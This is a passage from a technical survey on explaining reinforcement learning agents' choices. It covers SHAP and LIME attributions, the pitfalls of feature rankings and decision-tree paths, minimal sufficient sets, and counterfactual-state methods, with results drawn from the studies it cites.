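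They also checked whether features with large SHAP values matter for the agent's success. For each feature, they averaged the size of its SHAP values over 1,000 states. Then they replaced the feature with its average value for entire episodes and recorded the agent's total reward. If SHAP identifies what the agent needs, hiding features with larger values should leave less reward, and the correlation should be strongly negative:

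| Task | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Swimmer | −0.91 |
| Lunar Lander | −0.83 |
| Walker | −0.69 |
| Ant | −0.56 |
| Half Cheetah | −0.53 |
| Hopper | −0.04 |

Hopper is a one-legged robot that falls over easily. Hiding any one of its 11 features from the trained agent ruined its performance, whatever the feature's SHAP values. When Engelhardt and colleagues trained new agents without one of the features, most reached roughly 3,000 points or more, compared with about 3,660 for the original. So the trained agent relied on each feature, even though a new agent could usually learn the task without it.

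SVERL's distinction between behaviour and outcomes partly explains this mismatch. The SHAP values measure effects on the agent's actions, while the test measures reward. A sensor reading that changes a joint's torque only slightly may still be needed to keep the robot upright. Engelhardt and colleagues saw this pattern in other tasks too. When hiding a feature with a low SHAP value ruined an episode, the robot had usually fallen over or left the range of positions that the simulator allows. They suspect that interactions between features also contribute to the mismatch, because hiding several features that seemed unimportant individually often led to complete failure.

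The study shows that a small SHAP value is no evidence that an agent can do without a feature, but it doesn't show that SHAP misrepresents what influences an action. Whether the size of SHAP values can be used to rank features at all is a separate problem.

Engelhardt and colleagues also warn against a common misreading of SHAP values over time, which takes a change of sign as a sudden change in what matters to the agent's decision. In Swimmer, one velocity contributes strongly to the first rotor's movement in one direction, and a moment later just as strongly in the other. This happens because the rotor has reversed. The SHAP values have to add up to the difference between the action and its average, so the largest of them reverses too.

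### Signed weights from a simple model

LIME gets signed attributions by replacing the policy with a simpler one near the state in question. It generates many similar states, records what the policy does in each, and fits a linear model to the answers, with more weight on the closest states. Suppose that, near the junction, the model for turning left is

P(left) ≈ 0.5 + 0.04 × (people in the right corridor) − 0.05 × (extra steps on the left)

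When ten people are in the right corridor and the left route is two steps longer, the crowd adds 0.4 to the model's output for turning left and the extra distance subtracts 0.1. With a second model for turning right, we could subtract each feature's contribution to that action from its contribution to turning left, as with Shapley values.

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) uses LIME's weights to find readable rules in an agent's behaviour. For each decision in a sample, LIME estimates how much each feature contributes to performing or not performing each action. The method adds up these weights over the sample. A standard rule-learning algorithm then looks for conditions that predict the agent's choices. At each step, it multiplies the usual measure of how informative a condition is by the total weight of the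 feature in that condition, so it favours features that seem to influence the agent.

The algorithm learns positive and negative rules separately. For a positive rule, it looks for conditions that distinguish the states where the agent took an action from those where it took a different one. For a negative rule, it compares the states where the action had the lowest Q-value with those where the agent took it. In one version of Pac-Man, a negative rule was that the agent avoids going north if there is a wall to the north. A positive rule was that it goes north if the nearest pellet is to the north, the second ghost is to the west, and there is no wall to the north or west.

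A positive rule for the chosen action and a negative rule for the foil would together make a short contrastive explanation. Tappler and colleagues instead used their rules to find and repair weaknesses in the policy. They extended the rules to similar situations, for example by symmetry, and made the agent follow them. In eleven environments, this exposed situations that the agent handled badly, and following the useful rules increased its reward. But a rule can improve an agent without describing how the agent chose its actions before, so the gain in reward is weak evidence that the rules are faithful.

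The weights depend on the states that LIME generates by varying features independently, as the marginal approach does. In Pac-Man, four features record the direction of the nearest pellet, so LIME may give the policy a state in which that pellet is both north and south. Adding up the weights over many states also loses detail, because the total may not match a feature's effect in the state being explained.

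The negative rules describe only when an action is the worst available, whereas people often ask about an alternative that looked nearly as good as the chosen action. If turning right came a close second, there may be no negative rule to explain why the robot didn't do it.

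## Does the order of features show how important they are?

Many explanations of an agent's action list features, such as "crowd, battery, distance". Whether the first feature matters most, as readers tend to assume, depends on where the order came from. A program may have sorted the features by score, or copied the order in which a decision tree tests them. It may have added or removed features one at a time until it found a set that was enough to explain the action. Or the agent itself may use a fixed order of priority, in which a lower feature only breaks ties.

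### Ranking by score

A list sorted by score leaves out the sizes and signs of the scores. When the delivery robot with five reward types turned left at a junction, the largest difference was 5 points for energy, which counted against turning left. A program that sorts the types by size would still list energy first. Comfort and time tie at 1 point each, with opposite signs, so the program has to list one before the other, perhaps only because it came first in the table. Sorted lists of features can have the same problems.

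A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the scores are. Scores of 5.0, 0.2 and 0.1 give the same ranking as 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9. In the first case the top feature outweighs the other two combined, but in the second the other two together count for nearly twice as much as the top one. Beechey and Şimşek's fast approximation of Shapley values had typical errors of nearly 0.1, which would be enough to reorder the second ranking.

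Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose the robot's policy relies equally on two cameras that both show the crowd. Shapley values would split the credit between them, so a crowd worth 3 points would appear as two features worth 1.5 each, and both would rank below a battery reading worth 2. A method that disturbs one camera at a time might give both a score near zero, because the other camera still shows the crowd.

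Permutation ranking, a method of this kind, replaces one feature's value in a state with values from other states, leaves the other features unchanged, and counts how often the agent's action changes. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies it to an agent that chooses doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs from 47 features of a patient's condition. COOL-MC is a program that finds every state a trained policy can reach and calculates the exact probabilities of events under that policy. The agent's patients survived with a probability of 87.5%, the highest that any policy can achieve in this model.

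The amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours ranked first in 93.4% of the states. Removing this feature from the network also reduced survival more than removing any other. Gross concludes that the policy relies almost entirely on earlier doses instead of the patient's changing condition, and may have learned simply to continue or adjust the last dose.

The evidence shows that the previous dose is the most influential single feature, but the conclusion goes further. The method labels each state only with the feature that changed the action most often when scrambled, so the label doesn't show whether that feature led by a little or a lot. Many of the other 46 features also describe overlapping aspects of the patient's health, such as blood chemistry and organ function. If the program scrambles one of them, the rest still show how ill the patient is. A fairer comparison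 would scramble all the clinical features together. Gross also notes that dosing history and clinical state are correlated by construction in this model, so the previous dose may carry information about the patient. It is still reasonable to worry that the policy could fail where this correlation doesn't hold.

A second study, Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, shows that a ranking can change completely with the outcome it concerns. Its agent orders blood platelets, which expire within five days. The features include the day of the week, the order still to be delivered, and the stock with one, two, three, four and five days left. Under the trained policy, the chance of running out within 200 steps is 2.9%, and the chance of filling the store completely, which risks waste, is about 1.1%. Gross removed each feature in turn by setting its connections in the network's first layer to zero:

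| Feature removed | Change in the chance of running out | Change in the chance of a full store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stock with five days left | +1,048% | −3% |
| Stock with four days left | +883% | +22% |
| Stock with one day left | A decrease of at most 30% | +37% |
| Order still to be delivered | None | None |

The freshest stock comes first in one ranking and is slightly harmful in the other. The oldest stock is the reverse. Being first also means very different things in the two columns. Without the freshest stock as an input, the chance of running out rises from 2.9% to about 33%, while without the oldest stock, the chance of a full store rises only from about 1.1% to 1.4%. (Setting a connection to zero has the same effect as telling the policy that there is no stock of that age. This is a false report, which isn't the same as withholding the information.)

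The order still to be delivered had no effect on either probability, but permutation ranked it first in some of the states the policy reaches. This may be because the model alternates between placing an order and meeting the day's demand. If the model clears this order after each delivery, the feature is always zero when the policy selects how much to order. Setting it to zero would then change nothing, while permutation could replace the zero with a value that never occurs at that step.

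Gross also calculates the average number of steps it takes to reach a state where each feature ranks first. The oldest stock ranks first immediately, the day of the week after about three steps, and the stock with three days left after about 21. This puts the features in yet another order, but it measures how soon each one first matters most, not how much it matters.

Averaging over states can hide the importance of a feature that is rarely relevant. Suppose that in 98 out of 100 states the distance scores 1 and the battery 0, while in the other two the battery is nearly flat and scores 40, with distance still at 1. Distance then has the higher average, 1 against 0.8, although the battery matters far more when the robot is about to stop in the corridor. If the scores have signs, the average can be zero for a feature that always matters. For example, a crowd on the right might add 3 points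 to the preference for left in half the states, and a crowd on the left might subtract 3 in the other half.

Looking at actions separately can preserve more detail. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) learn logical rules for an agent's actions from its recorded behaviour. They then use feature coverage to measure how much each feature figures in the agent's decisions, and report that it is more detailed than standard global importance scores. Feature coverage still summarises many decisions, so it can't replace scores for the specific decision being explained.

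### The order of tests in a tree

A decision tree applies one test at a time, starting at the root, and each result leads to another test or to an action. Researchers often train a tree to imitate an agent and then present the path to an action as the explanation for it. Every path begins with the root test, which makes that test look like the main reason.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that it may be no reason at all. Their proof uses the function

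f(x₁, …, x_m) = x₁ or x₂ or … or x_m

which is 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. Suppose that a robot stops whenever any of its m sensors detects an obstacle. A tree that reproduces this rule has to check some sensor first. If that sensor detects something, the robot stops, and if not, the tree faces the same problem with one sensor fewer. Whatever order the tree uses, it must therefore contain a path on which the first m − 1 sensors detect nothing and the last one detects an obstacle. This path has m tests, but the last reading alone guarantees that the robot stops. The root test could have come out either way.

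A path in a decision tree is redundant if a smaller set of its features guarantees the same outcome. In one example, from a tool designed to produce small, readable trees, a path tests five features in turn, but the third and fifth guarantee the outcome whatever the values of the other three. So the root and two other tests, 60% of the path, are unnecessary.

Unnecessary tests are common in practice. Izza and colleagues trained trees on a large collection of public datasets with two learning programs, and on average 32.1% of the paths contained unnecessary tests with one program and 46.9% with the other. Even in trees that other researchers had published as optimal, usually more than half the paths contained them. In one very deep tree, a path of length 40 could be reduced to an explanation with five or six features. Finding the unnecessary tests takes well under a second per tree on average,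 so there is little reason to show users the whole path.

These were classification trees, not imitations of agents, but the reasoning applies to any tree that outputs one of several actions. For trees that imitate agents, the figures may understate how many tests are unnecessary, because a guarantee in this strict sense has to hold for every combination of feature values, including ones the agent could never encounter. A guarantee that only had to cover possible states might need fewer tests.

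Learning programs commonly choose the root of a tree because it separates the training examples better than any other single test. The root is therefore likely to be useful across many states, though not necessarily in the one the bystander asked about. With m equally reliable sensors, any of them could be the root of an equally accurate tree, so being the root doesn't show that a sensor is more useful than the others.

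A rule list has the same structure in a simpler form. Suppose the robot follows these rules and uses the first that applies:

1. If the battery is below 10%, go to the charger.
2. If the right corridor is crowded, turn left.
3. Otherwise, turn right.

When the robot turns left, it has checked the battery first. The battery explains why it turned left rather than going to the charger, and the crowd explains why it didn't turn right. A rule's position shows which rule takes precedence when several apply, but not which condition answers the bystander's question, because that depends on the foil.

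Linear model trees use order in another way. Each path ends in a linear formula instead of a fixed action, and the formula's weights give the feature attributions. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees with User Adapted Visualization*, built such trees to imitate a neural network that docks a simulated vessel. They ordered the features to guide where the tree splits, which made the trees more accurate and quicker to build.

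That ordering helps the program search for a good tree, and a better imitation makes the attributions more trustworthy. But the attributions come from the formula at the end of the path. A feature could decide which formula applies and have a weight of zero in it, so someone who read only the attributions would miss it. The splits alone don't show which features determine how hard the vessel turns.

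### The order in which features are added or removed

The shorter explanations that Izza and colleagues compute are minimal sufficient sets. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the outcome, and minimal if it stops being sufficient when any one of them is removed. The usual way to find one is simple:

1. Start with all the features.
2. Pick a feature and check whether the outcome could change if its value were free to vary along with those already removed.
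3. If it couldn't, remove the feature. Otherwise, keep it.
4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

The explanation depends on the order in which the program tries to remove features. Suppose the right corridor is both crowded and blocked by a closed door, and either is enough to make the robot turn left. If the program tries the crowd first, it removes the crowd, because the door still guarantees a left turn, and then has to keep the door. If it tries the door first, it removes the door and keeps the crowd. Both explanations are correct and minimal, and neither shows that the feature it contains matters more than the other.

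Sonna and Grastien (2025) make the same point about the algorithm in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, and add that it may not find the set with the fewest features. There can be many alternative sets. Izza and colleagues found 39 different minimal sets, each with two to four features, for a single path of ten tests in one of their trees.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, measured how much the order matters for neural networks. Their method uses a verification program to prove that a set of pixels is sufficient, meaning that the network's answer stays the same if every other pixel changes by no more than a small amount. To save time, it starts with a simplified version of the network and adds detail only when a proof fails. In one experiment with images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, they compared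 three orders:

| Order in which the program tries to remove pixels | Mean number of pixels left | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By how sensitive the network is to them | 153 | 136 |
| By their Shapley values | 176 | 150 |
| By their position in the image | 231 | 161 |

With the same network and the same definition of a good explanation, going through the pixels by position left about 50% more of them than going through them by sensitivity. Results vary widely between images, so the averages are a poor guide to any one image. The paper is also inconsistent about the sensitivity order, which starts with the least sensitive pixels in one passage and the most sensitive in another. Starting with the least sensitive makes more sense, because the program is most likely to remove the pixels it tries first.

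The size of the explanation also depended on how far the other pixels could vary. Bassan and colleagues found that reducing the permitted change from 0.012 to 0.007 cut the average set from 219 pixels to 59. Whether a pixel is in the explanation can therefore depend on a setting that has nothing to do with the network. The networks were image classifiers, but the same procedure would work for an agent that picks one action from a list, and its result would depend on the order of the features for the same reason.

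A single minimal set can't show whether a feature was necessary. Sonna and Grastien, who study discrimination in credit decisions, rely on a theorem by Darwiche and Hirth, which states that a decision depends on a protected feature, such as gender, exactly when every minimal set for the decision includes that feature. If changing the feature alone would not alter the decision, the other features are sufficient, and the program can reduce them to a minimal set that leaves it out. Conversely, if even one minimal set leaves the feature out, changing it can't alter the decision.

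The quickest way to find out whether a feature was necessary is therefore to change only that feature. In the corridor example, this test shows that neither the crowd nor the door was necessary, although the robot would have turned right if both had been absent. So finding that a feature was unnecessary doesn't prove that it had nothing to do with the action.

An explanation can also depend on a feature that it doesn't list. In Sonna and Grastien's main example, a man receives a good credit rating. The explanation cites his age, savings, marital status, the length of his last loan and the purpose of the new one, but not his gender. However, their data include no single woman who wanted a loan for a car, so this explanation can only apply to men.

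Order also affects how much credit each feature gets. Suppose feature A is a crowd in the right corridor and feature B is a fragile parcel. The robot's preference for left over right, measured as a gap between Q-values, is 0 if it is given neither fact, 1 if given only A, 0 if given only B, and 4 if given both. A fragile parcel doesn't change the preference by itself, but it makes a collision much worse.

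| Method | Credit for A | Credit for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add A first, then B | 1 | 3 |
| Add B first, then A | 4 | 0 |
| Average of the two (Shapley value) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Remove each one alone from the full set | 4 | 3 |

B appears three times as important as A if A goes first, but appears to have no importance if B goes first. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, ranks A above B.

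That ranking still depends on a convention. A alone is worth 1 point, B alone is worth nothing, and the remaining 3 points arise only when both are present. The Shapley value divides those 3 points equally, but B would rank first if it received more than two thirds of them. Removing each feature from the full set gives the same ranking as the Shapley value, but the scores add up to 7 while the gap is 4, because this method counts the shared 3 points twice.

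A search for the smallest set that makes the robot prefer left would return only A, because A is enough to make the gap positive. The explanation would leave out the fragile parcel, which accounts for most of the preference's strength if it is added second and more than a third on average. Leaving it out is correct if the bystander wants to know why the robot prefers left at all, but not if they want to know why it prefers left so strongly.

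### Orders of priority

A lexicographic rule compares options in the way that a dictionary orders words, moving on to the next feature only if the options tie on all the earlier ones. Option a beats option b if, for some k,

f₁(a) = f₁(b), …, f_{k−1}(a) = f_{k−1}(b), and f_k(a) > f_k(b)

where f₁ is the feature with the highest priority and larger values are better. Bonet and Geffner's program for everyday decisions compares goals in this way.

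Here the order of the features shows their importance by definition, because no advantage on a lower feature can make up for a disadvantage on a higher one. If the robot ranks safety above speed, it will take a detour of any length to avoid the slightest extra risk. Such a rule also makes contrastive explanation easy, because the first feature on which the two actions differ decides between them. The features above it are the same for both actions, and those below it don't affect the choice.

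Even so, the feature at the top of the order may not determine most choices. If the corridors are nearly always equally safe, most of the robot's decisions will depend on speed, and a count of how often each feature was decisive would put speed first. Safety is more important in the sense that it would take priority whenever the two conflicted, but such conflicts may be rare.

An agent can give one feature a large weight without giving it strict priority. The platelet agent that Gross trained loses 5 points for every unit it can't supply and 1 point for every unit that expires, so six expired units count for more than one missing unit. If avoiding shortages had strict priority, no amount of waste could justify even a tiny increase in the expected shortage. Most reinforcement learning agents add up rewards in this way, so an explanation that describes their lower-ranked reasons as tie-breakers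 would be unfaithful.

Strict priority also works badly with measurements that vary continuously. Two corridors almost never have exactly the same risk of collision, so the robot would rarely get as far as comparing speed. A designer might tell it to treat small differences as ties, but this can make its preferences go round in a circle. Suppose that the robot ignores differences in risk of less than one percentage point:

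| Corridor | Risk of collision | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 0% | 6 |
| Middle | 0.8% | 5 |
| Right | 1.6% | 4 |

Middle beats left because it is shorter and their risks count as equal. Right beats middle for the same reason. But left beats right, because the difference between their risks is too large to ignore. If the robot compares two corridors at a time and keeps the winner, its final choice depends on which pair it starts with. The bystander could hear an accurate explanation of each comparison and still not learn why the robot ended up in that corridor.

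### What a ranked list can support

Suppose the bystander asks why the robot turned left rather than right, and gets the answer "crowd, battery, distance". If these are only names sorted by score, the bystander can conclude only that the crowd scored highest under that method. The list doesn't show whether the battery counted for or against turning left, or whether the robot would have turned right if the crowd hadn't been there. If the names come from a tree's path or a minimal set, the bystander can treat them as conditions that together were enough for the action, at least in the tree or the network that the program checked, but should ignore their order.

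The order is much more informative if each item has a signed number and the numbers add up to the gap between the two actions' Q-values. Differences between reward types add up this way, so taking the largest first produces the shortest sufficient explanation. Shapley values for the gap do too if the gap is zero when every feature is missing, though they also depend on what the method substitutes for a missing feature.

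Even then, the largest reason may not be decisive. Suppose the crowd contributes +3, the battery +2 and the distance −1, so that left wins by 4 points. The crowd is the main reason for turning left. But if the corridor cleared and the crowd's contribution fell to zero without changing the others, left would still win by 1 point and the robot would still turn left.

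## What change in the state would have changed the action?

If clearing the corridor wouldn't have made the robot turn right, the bystander may ask what would have. The answer is a counterfactual state, which is a state close to the actual one in which the agent would act differently. Finding one is a search problem. Given a policy π, the actual state s₀ and a distance d between states, the minimal counterfactual state is

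s* = the state s′ with the smallest d(s₀, s′) such that π(s′) ≠ π(s₀)

If the bystander has a foil a′ in mind, the condition becomes π(s′) = a′.

The choice of distance can decide the answer. In the building with the crowded corridor, the left route takes four steps and the right route two. Suppose that the crowd consists of ten people, that each adds one percentage point to the chance of a bump, and that only the size of the crowd and the length of the left route can change:

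| How to measure distance | Nearest states in which the robot turns right |
| --- | --- |
| One step counts as much as one person | The left route is three steps longer, or it is two steps longer and the crowd has one person fewer |
| One metre counts as much as one person, and a step is three metres | The crowd has five people fewer |
| Count the features that change | The crowd has at most five people, or the left route takes at least seven steps |

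The robot's policy is the same in all three rows, but switching from steps to metres changes the explanation from one about the left route to one about the crowd. Under the last measure, an empty corridor is just as close to the actual state as one with five people in it, so the explanation no longer shows where the robot's choice changes.

### Redrawing the screen

When the state is an image, the smallest pixel change that would switch the network's action is often useless as an explanation, because it may be too small for anyone to see. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to generate altered screens that look like the real game.

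Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, measure distance inside the agent's own network. Its second-to-last layer summarises the screen in 256 numbers, and the last layer turns these into action probabilities. The method trains four components around this agent:

- An encoder compresses the screen into 16 numbers.
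- A discriminator tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from those 16 numbers. The encoder learns to defeat it, so the numbers end up with little information about the agent's choice.
- A generator redraws the screen from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities. It has to use the probabilities, because the encoder has removed that information from everything else it receives.
- A Wasserstein autoencoder translates the agent's 256 numbers into a space of 128 numbers, where moving a short way from a real state should still give a realistic one.

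To explain a decision, the method starts at the point z₀ that represents the actual screen and searches for the point z that minimises

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(z, a′))

where π(z, a′) is the probability of the foil at z. The first term keeps z near the start, and the second falls as the foil becomes more likely. The generator then draws a screen from the original 16 numbers and the new action probabilities.

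Olson and colleagues typically trained the generator on 25 million game states, although a tenth of that was enough for meaningful results. They also tried a much simpler method, which searches 25 million recorded states for the nearest one where the agent took the other action. This method always returns a real game screen, but even with that many to choose from, some of the screens weren't close to the original.

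The generative method is trained without checking that the agent would choose the foil if it received the finished picture. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) ran this check in *GANterfactual-RL* and found that the agent chose the foil only 17% to 28% of the time. Their own method sorts recorded states into groups by the action the agent chose, then trains a generator to translate a state from one group to another, much like turning photographs of horses into photographs of zebras.

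The method trains two networks. The discriminator learns to tell real screens from generated ones and to predict which action goes with a screen. The generator learns to produce screens that the discriminator classifies as real and matches to the foil, the alternative action being asked about. The generator must also be able to turn the changed screen back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. The method needs only pairs of states and actions, so it works without access to the agent's network.

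The choice of training data matters. Huber and colleagues let the agent make random moves 20% of the time to reach more varied states, but discarded the random actions themselves. They also removed duplicates and balanced the number of examples per action. Without these steps, the success rate for one Pac-Man agent fell from 59% to 45%. For the Space Invaders agents, they left out the balancing and most of the duplicate removal, to stay closer to the earlier study. Their method beat the earlier one for all five agents they tested:

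| Agent | Agent chooses the foil: GANterfactual-RL / Olson and colleagues | Pixel values left unchanged: GANterfactual-RL / Olson and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pac-Man, standard rewards | 59% / 28% | 73% / 33% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 49% / 20% | 70% / 32% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for survival | 46% / 20% | 45% / 32% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% / 18% | 97% / 89% |
| Space Invaders, unable to see its own ship | 53% / 17% | 96% / 94% |

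In 30% to 54% of cases, even the better method produces a picture that is supposed to change the agent's action but does not. One likely reason is that the generator is trained against a discriminator that only approximates the agent's choices. Another is that these agents receive the last four frames of the game, while the generator draws only one. Huber and colleagues copied this frame four times for the test, which removes any sign of movement. A program could run the agent on every picture and discard the failures, but this would leave some questions unanswered.

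When a picture does pass the test, it can settle a question that a saliency map leaves open. In one example, Pac-Man doesn't take the shortest path to a pill. A ghost may be keeping Pac-Man away, or the agent may not have learned the path. In the counterfactual screen, the ghost is gone and Pac-Man takes the path, which suggests the ghost was why it avoided the path before.

### Mapping the states around a decision

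If the state is a short list of features with discrete values, a program can search the actual states instead of generating new ones. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this for policies that always choose the same action in the same state. It measures the distance between two states by adding up the differences in numerical features, such as coordinates, and adding 1 for each categorical feature that differs, such as the passenger's location in Taxi. Moving the passenger to the opposite corner of the map therefore counts as much as moving the taxi by one square. The user decides how to divide the state into features and whether each one is numerical or categorical. If the passenger's location were given as coordinates, the same move would count several times more.

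The search works outwards from the actual state:

1. Put the actual state in a queue.
2. Take the next state from the queue and run the policy on it.
3. If the action is the same as the original one, add the state to the region. Then put all its unvisited neighbours, the states one unit away, in the queue.
4. If the action is different, record the state as a counterfactual and don't search beyond it.
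5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty, then keep the recorded counterfactuals closest to the actual state.

The robustness region contains every state that the search can reach through a series of single changes without the action ever changing. The minimal counterfactuals are the nearest states where the action does change. For large problems, a shorter version of the search stops once it has found all the minimal counterfactuals, without mapping the rest of the region.

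Every answer is true of the policy, because the program has run the policy on each state it reports. However, the search stops at the first state it finds in which the policy chooses a different action, even if that action is not the foil. If a bystander asks about turning right, the search might find a state in which the robot waits before it finds one in which the robot turns right, and the bystander would then get an explanation of when the robot would wait.

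Elashkin and Grumberg applied the method to Taxi agents at three stages of training. In one state, the taxi is on the same square as the passenger and should pick them up. The untrained agent drove north into a wall, and its region had nine states with no obvious connection. The half-trained and fully trained agents both picked up the passenger, and their region had three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger changed the action, as it should.

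In a second state, the taxi had to drive south to reach the passenger. The half-trained agent drove north, and its region contained only that state. The fully trained agent drove south, with a region of 125 of the 500 states. Elashkin and Grumberg conclude that, with training, regions shrink for actions that require precision and grow for general navigation. Two states are weak evidence for this. The comparison also mixes different actions, since in the case where the region shrank, the initial nine states were for driving north and the later three were for the pickup.

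Elashkin and Grumberg also tested an agent that has to reach a goal on a small empty grid. In one state it moved forward, and the region had 16 states, which formed a corridor towards the goal. In another it also moved forward, but the region had only two states, and placing the agent one cell higher made it turn right instead. They call the second decision brittle and say it shows a lack of confidence.

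The size of the region in which the agent's action stays the same doesn't show whether a flip to another action is harmful. The correct pickup in Taxi had a region of only three states, so a small region can mean either precision or fragility. On an empty grid, several routes to the goal can be equally short, and switching between them does no harm. Judging a flip requires comparing the values of the two actions in the new state.

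The method is most useful when a generally competent agent makes one catastrophic mistake, such as a taxi suddenly turning into a wall. An average score hides such a mistake, and a summary of the agent's usual behaviour may omit it. A tiny region suggests an isolated error, while a large one means that the agent would make the same mistake in many similar states. The counterfactuals show which features to change to make the mistake disappear. The Taxi experiments don't include such a mistake, because the fully trained agent chose correctly in both states. On the grid, however, the method revealed that an agent would turn into a wall if it faced another way, which ordinary testing had missed.

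### Counting the changes needed

The distance to a flip can also serve as a score for each feature. Li, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Decision Supports based on Theory of Mind Modeling*, change one feature at a time, in equal steps, until the recommended action changes. If q is the feature, its score is the smallest number of steps b for which

π(s + b·e_q) ≠ π(s)

where e_q changes feature q by one unit and leaves the others alone. The fewer steps a feature needs, the more important it is.

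They used this in a simulated bomb-disposal task with three features: the type of bomb, the distance to teammates and the time left. The agent recommends either defusing the bomb alone or calling for help. The program combines the scores with a model of what the participant seems to be considering, and mentions the most important feature that the participant is overlooking. If that feature is time, for example, the program warns that calling for help may take too long.

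These scores are easy to compute, but they too depend on the units used to measure each feature. In the first row of the robot's table, the left route needs three changes and the crowd needs five, so the route ranks first. If the route is measured in metres, it needs nine changes and the crowd ranks first. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their search relies on assumptions about the weights and distributions of features.

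The scores also don't distinguish reasons for an action from reasons against it. Strengthening a reason against an action can change the choice just as weakening a reason for it can, so the longer left route, which counts against turning left, can score higher than the crowd. When the right corridor is both crowded and blocked by a door, neither feature gets a score.

### Near in features, far in play

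Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, object to measuring the distance between states by their features. This approach comes from classification, where a typical user is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. A classifier treats each application separately, but an agent moves from one state to the next, and two states that look almost identical may be many actions apart.

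In one chess example, an algorithm designed for classifiers looks for a position in which a certain move would be best. It finds one very similar to the original, but no sequence of legal moves leads there. In an example from *ACTER* (2024), a car has crashed, and two counterfactual states show it safely in a different lane. The car could have moved to the right lane but not the left, where there was another vehicle. A state may also be reachable only through difficult or unlikely actions, or chance events may prevent the agent from reaching it.

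Gajcin and Dusparic go through seven criteria for counterfactuals in classification and adapt each one:

| Criterion | For a classifier | For a reinforcement learning agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validity | The model gives the desired output | The agent chooses the desired action, plan or policy |
| Proximity | The features are similar | The features, goals and objectives are similar, and few actions separate the states |
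| Actionability | Features such as age stay fixed | Anything that the environment's rules fix also stays fixed |
| Sparsity | Few features change | Few things change, allowing for how hard each is to change |
| Realism | The example resembles the training data | Still needs a definition, because there is no ready-made training set |
| Causality | Changes respect causal links between features, which are rarely known | Changes come from actions in the environment, which respect those links automatically |
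| Recourse | The user gets a list of changes to make | The user gets a sequence of actions that the environment allows |

An explanation may also need to change something other than the state's features, such as the agent's goal. A passenger in a self-driving taxi may wonder why it is taking a detour. A useful answer could be that the taxi is on its way to collect someone else, and would have taken the direct route if its goal had been to deliver the current passenger.

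The strength of the objection depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to bring about a different action needs a state they can reach. The bystander only wants to understand the turn, and "it would have gone right if the corridor had been empty" explains it even if the robot cannot clear the corridor. Elashkin and Grumberg take this view and accept that their regions may include unreachable states. In Taxi, only 404 of the 500 states are reachable. But a policy's response to an impossible state can be arbitrary, as with the road signs that the car never encounters. So it makes sense to require that a state could occur at some point, but requiring that the agent can reach it from the present state is often too strict.

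### Searching through actions

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, built a method around the stricter requirement. It searches for a sequence of actions A that leads from the actual state to one where the agent chooses the foil, and scores each sequence on three quantities:

- Reachability is the number of actions in A.
- Fidelity is 1 minus the probability that the agent's own policy would choose those actions, estimated from its Q-values.
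- Stochastic uncertainty is 1 minus the probability that the agent will choose the foil at the end of the sequence, estimated by running it repeatedly in a simulator.

Low values are better for all three. Fidelity is meant to exclude misleading answers. Suppose an agent would have gone to a door if it had picked up a red key, but it always prefers the blue key. The red-key state is reachable, but citing it would explain little about how this agent behaves. Fidelity also penalises long sequences, since each extra action lowers the sequence's probability, so length effectively counts twice.

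The program builds a tree of possible futures, extends the most promising branches, and keeps the best state in which the agent chooses the foil. Gajcin and Dusparic compared it with GANterfactual-RL on two small grid games with chance events. In GridWorld, the agent has to shoot a dragon, and trees can grow back in its way. In Frozen Lake, the agent may fail to move when on ice.

| Measure | GridWorld: GANterfactual-RL / RACCER | Frozen Lake: GANterfactual-RL / RACCER |
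| --- | --- | --- |
| Produced a counterfactual | 100% / 75.4% | 100% / 80.75% |
| State is possible in the game | 76% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Agent chooses the foil | 58% / 100% | 46% / 100% |
| Reachability, scaled from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) | 0.98 / 0.13 | 1.0 / 0.15 |

RACCER was almost certain to do better on the last three rows, because it only visits states that the game allows, discards those where the agent doesn't choose the foil, and optimises reachability directly. GANterfactual-RL was also made for images. The comparison still shows that similar-looking states could hardly ever be reached. In GridWorld, the two methods' states were almost equally close to the original in their features, at 0.98 and 0.99 out of 1.

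However, RACCER sometimes finds no counterfactual, as happened in 123 of 500 cases in GridWorld. In 80 of these, none existed because a well-trained agent would never choose the foil, but in the other 43 the search missed a possible one. When the agent would never take an action, telling the user so would be more informative than returning nothing.

Other methods change the actions that led to a state instead of the state itself. *ACTER* looks for changes to an agent's past actions that would have prevented a failure. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the smallest change to a sequence of continuous actions, such as doses or steering angles, that would have given a better outcome. Saulières counts six works that compare an agent's sequence with an altered one. These methods explain outcomes more than single choices.

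### A test on bike sharing

Most of these experiments used games, but *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compared four methods on a simulated bike-sharing network with five stations. Its state has 38 features, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station. At each step, the agent chooses a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to, and how many to move, up to ten.

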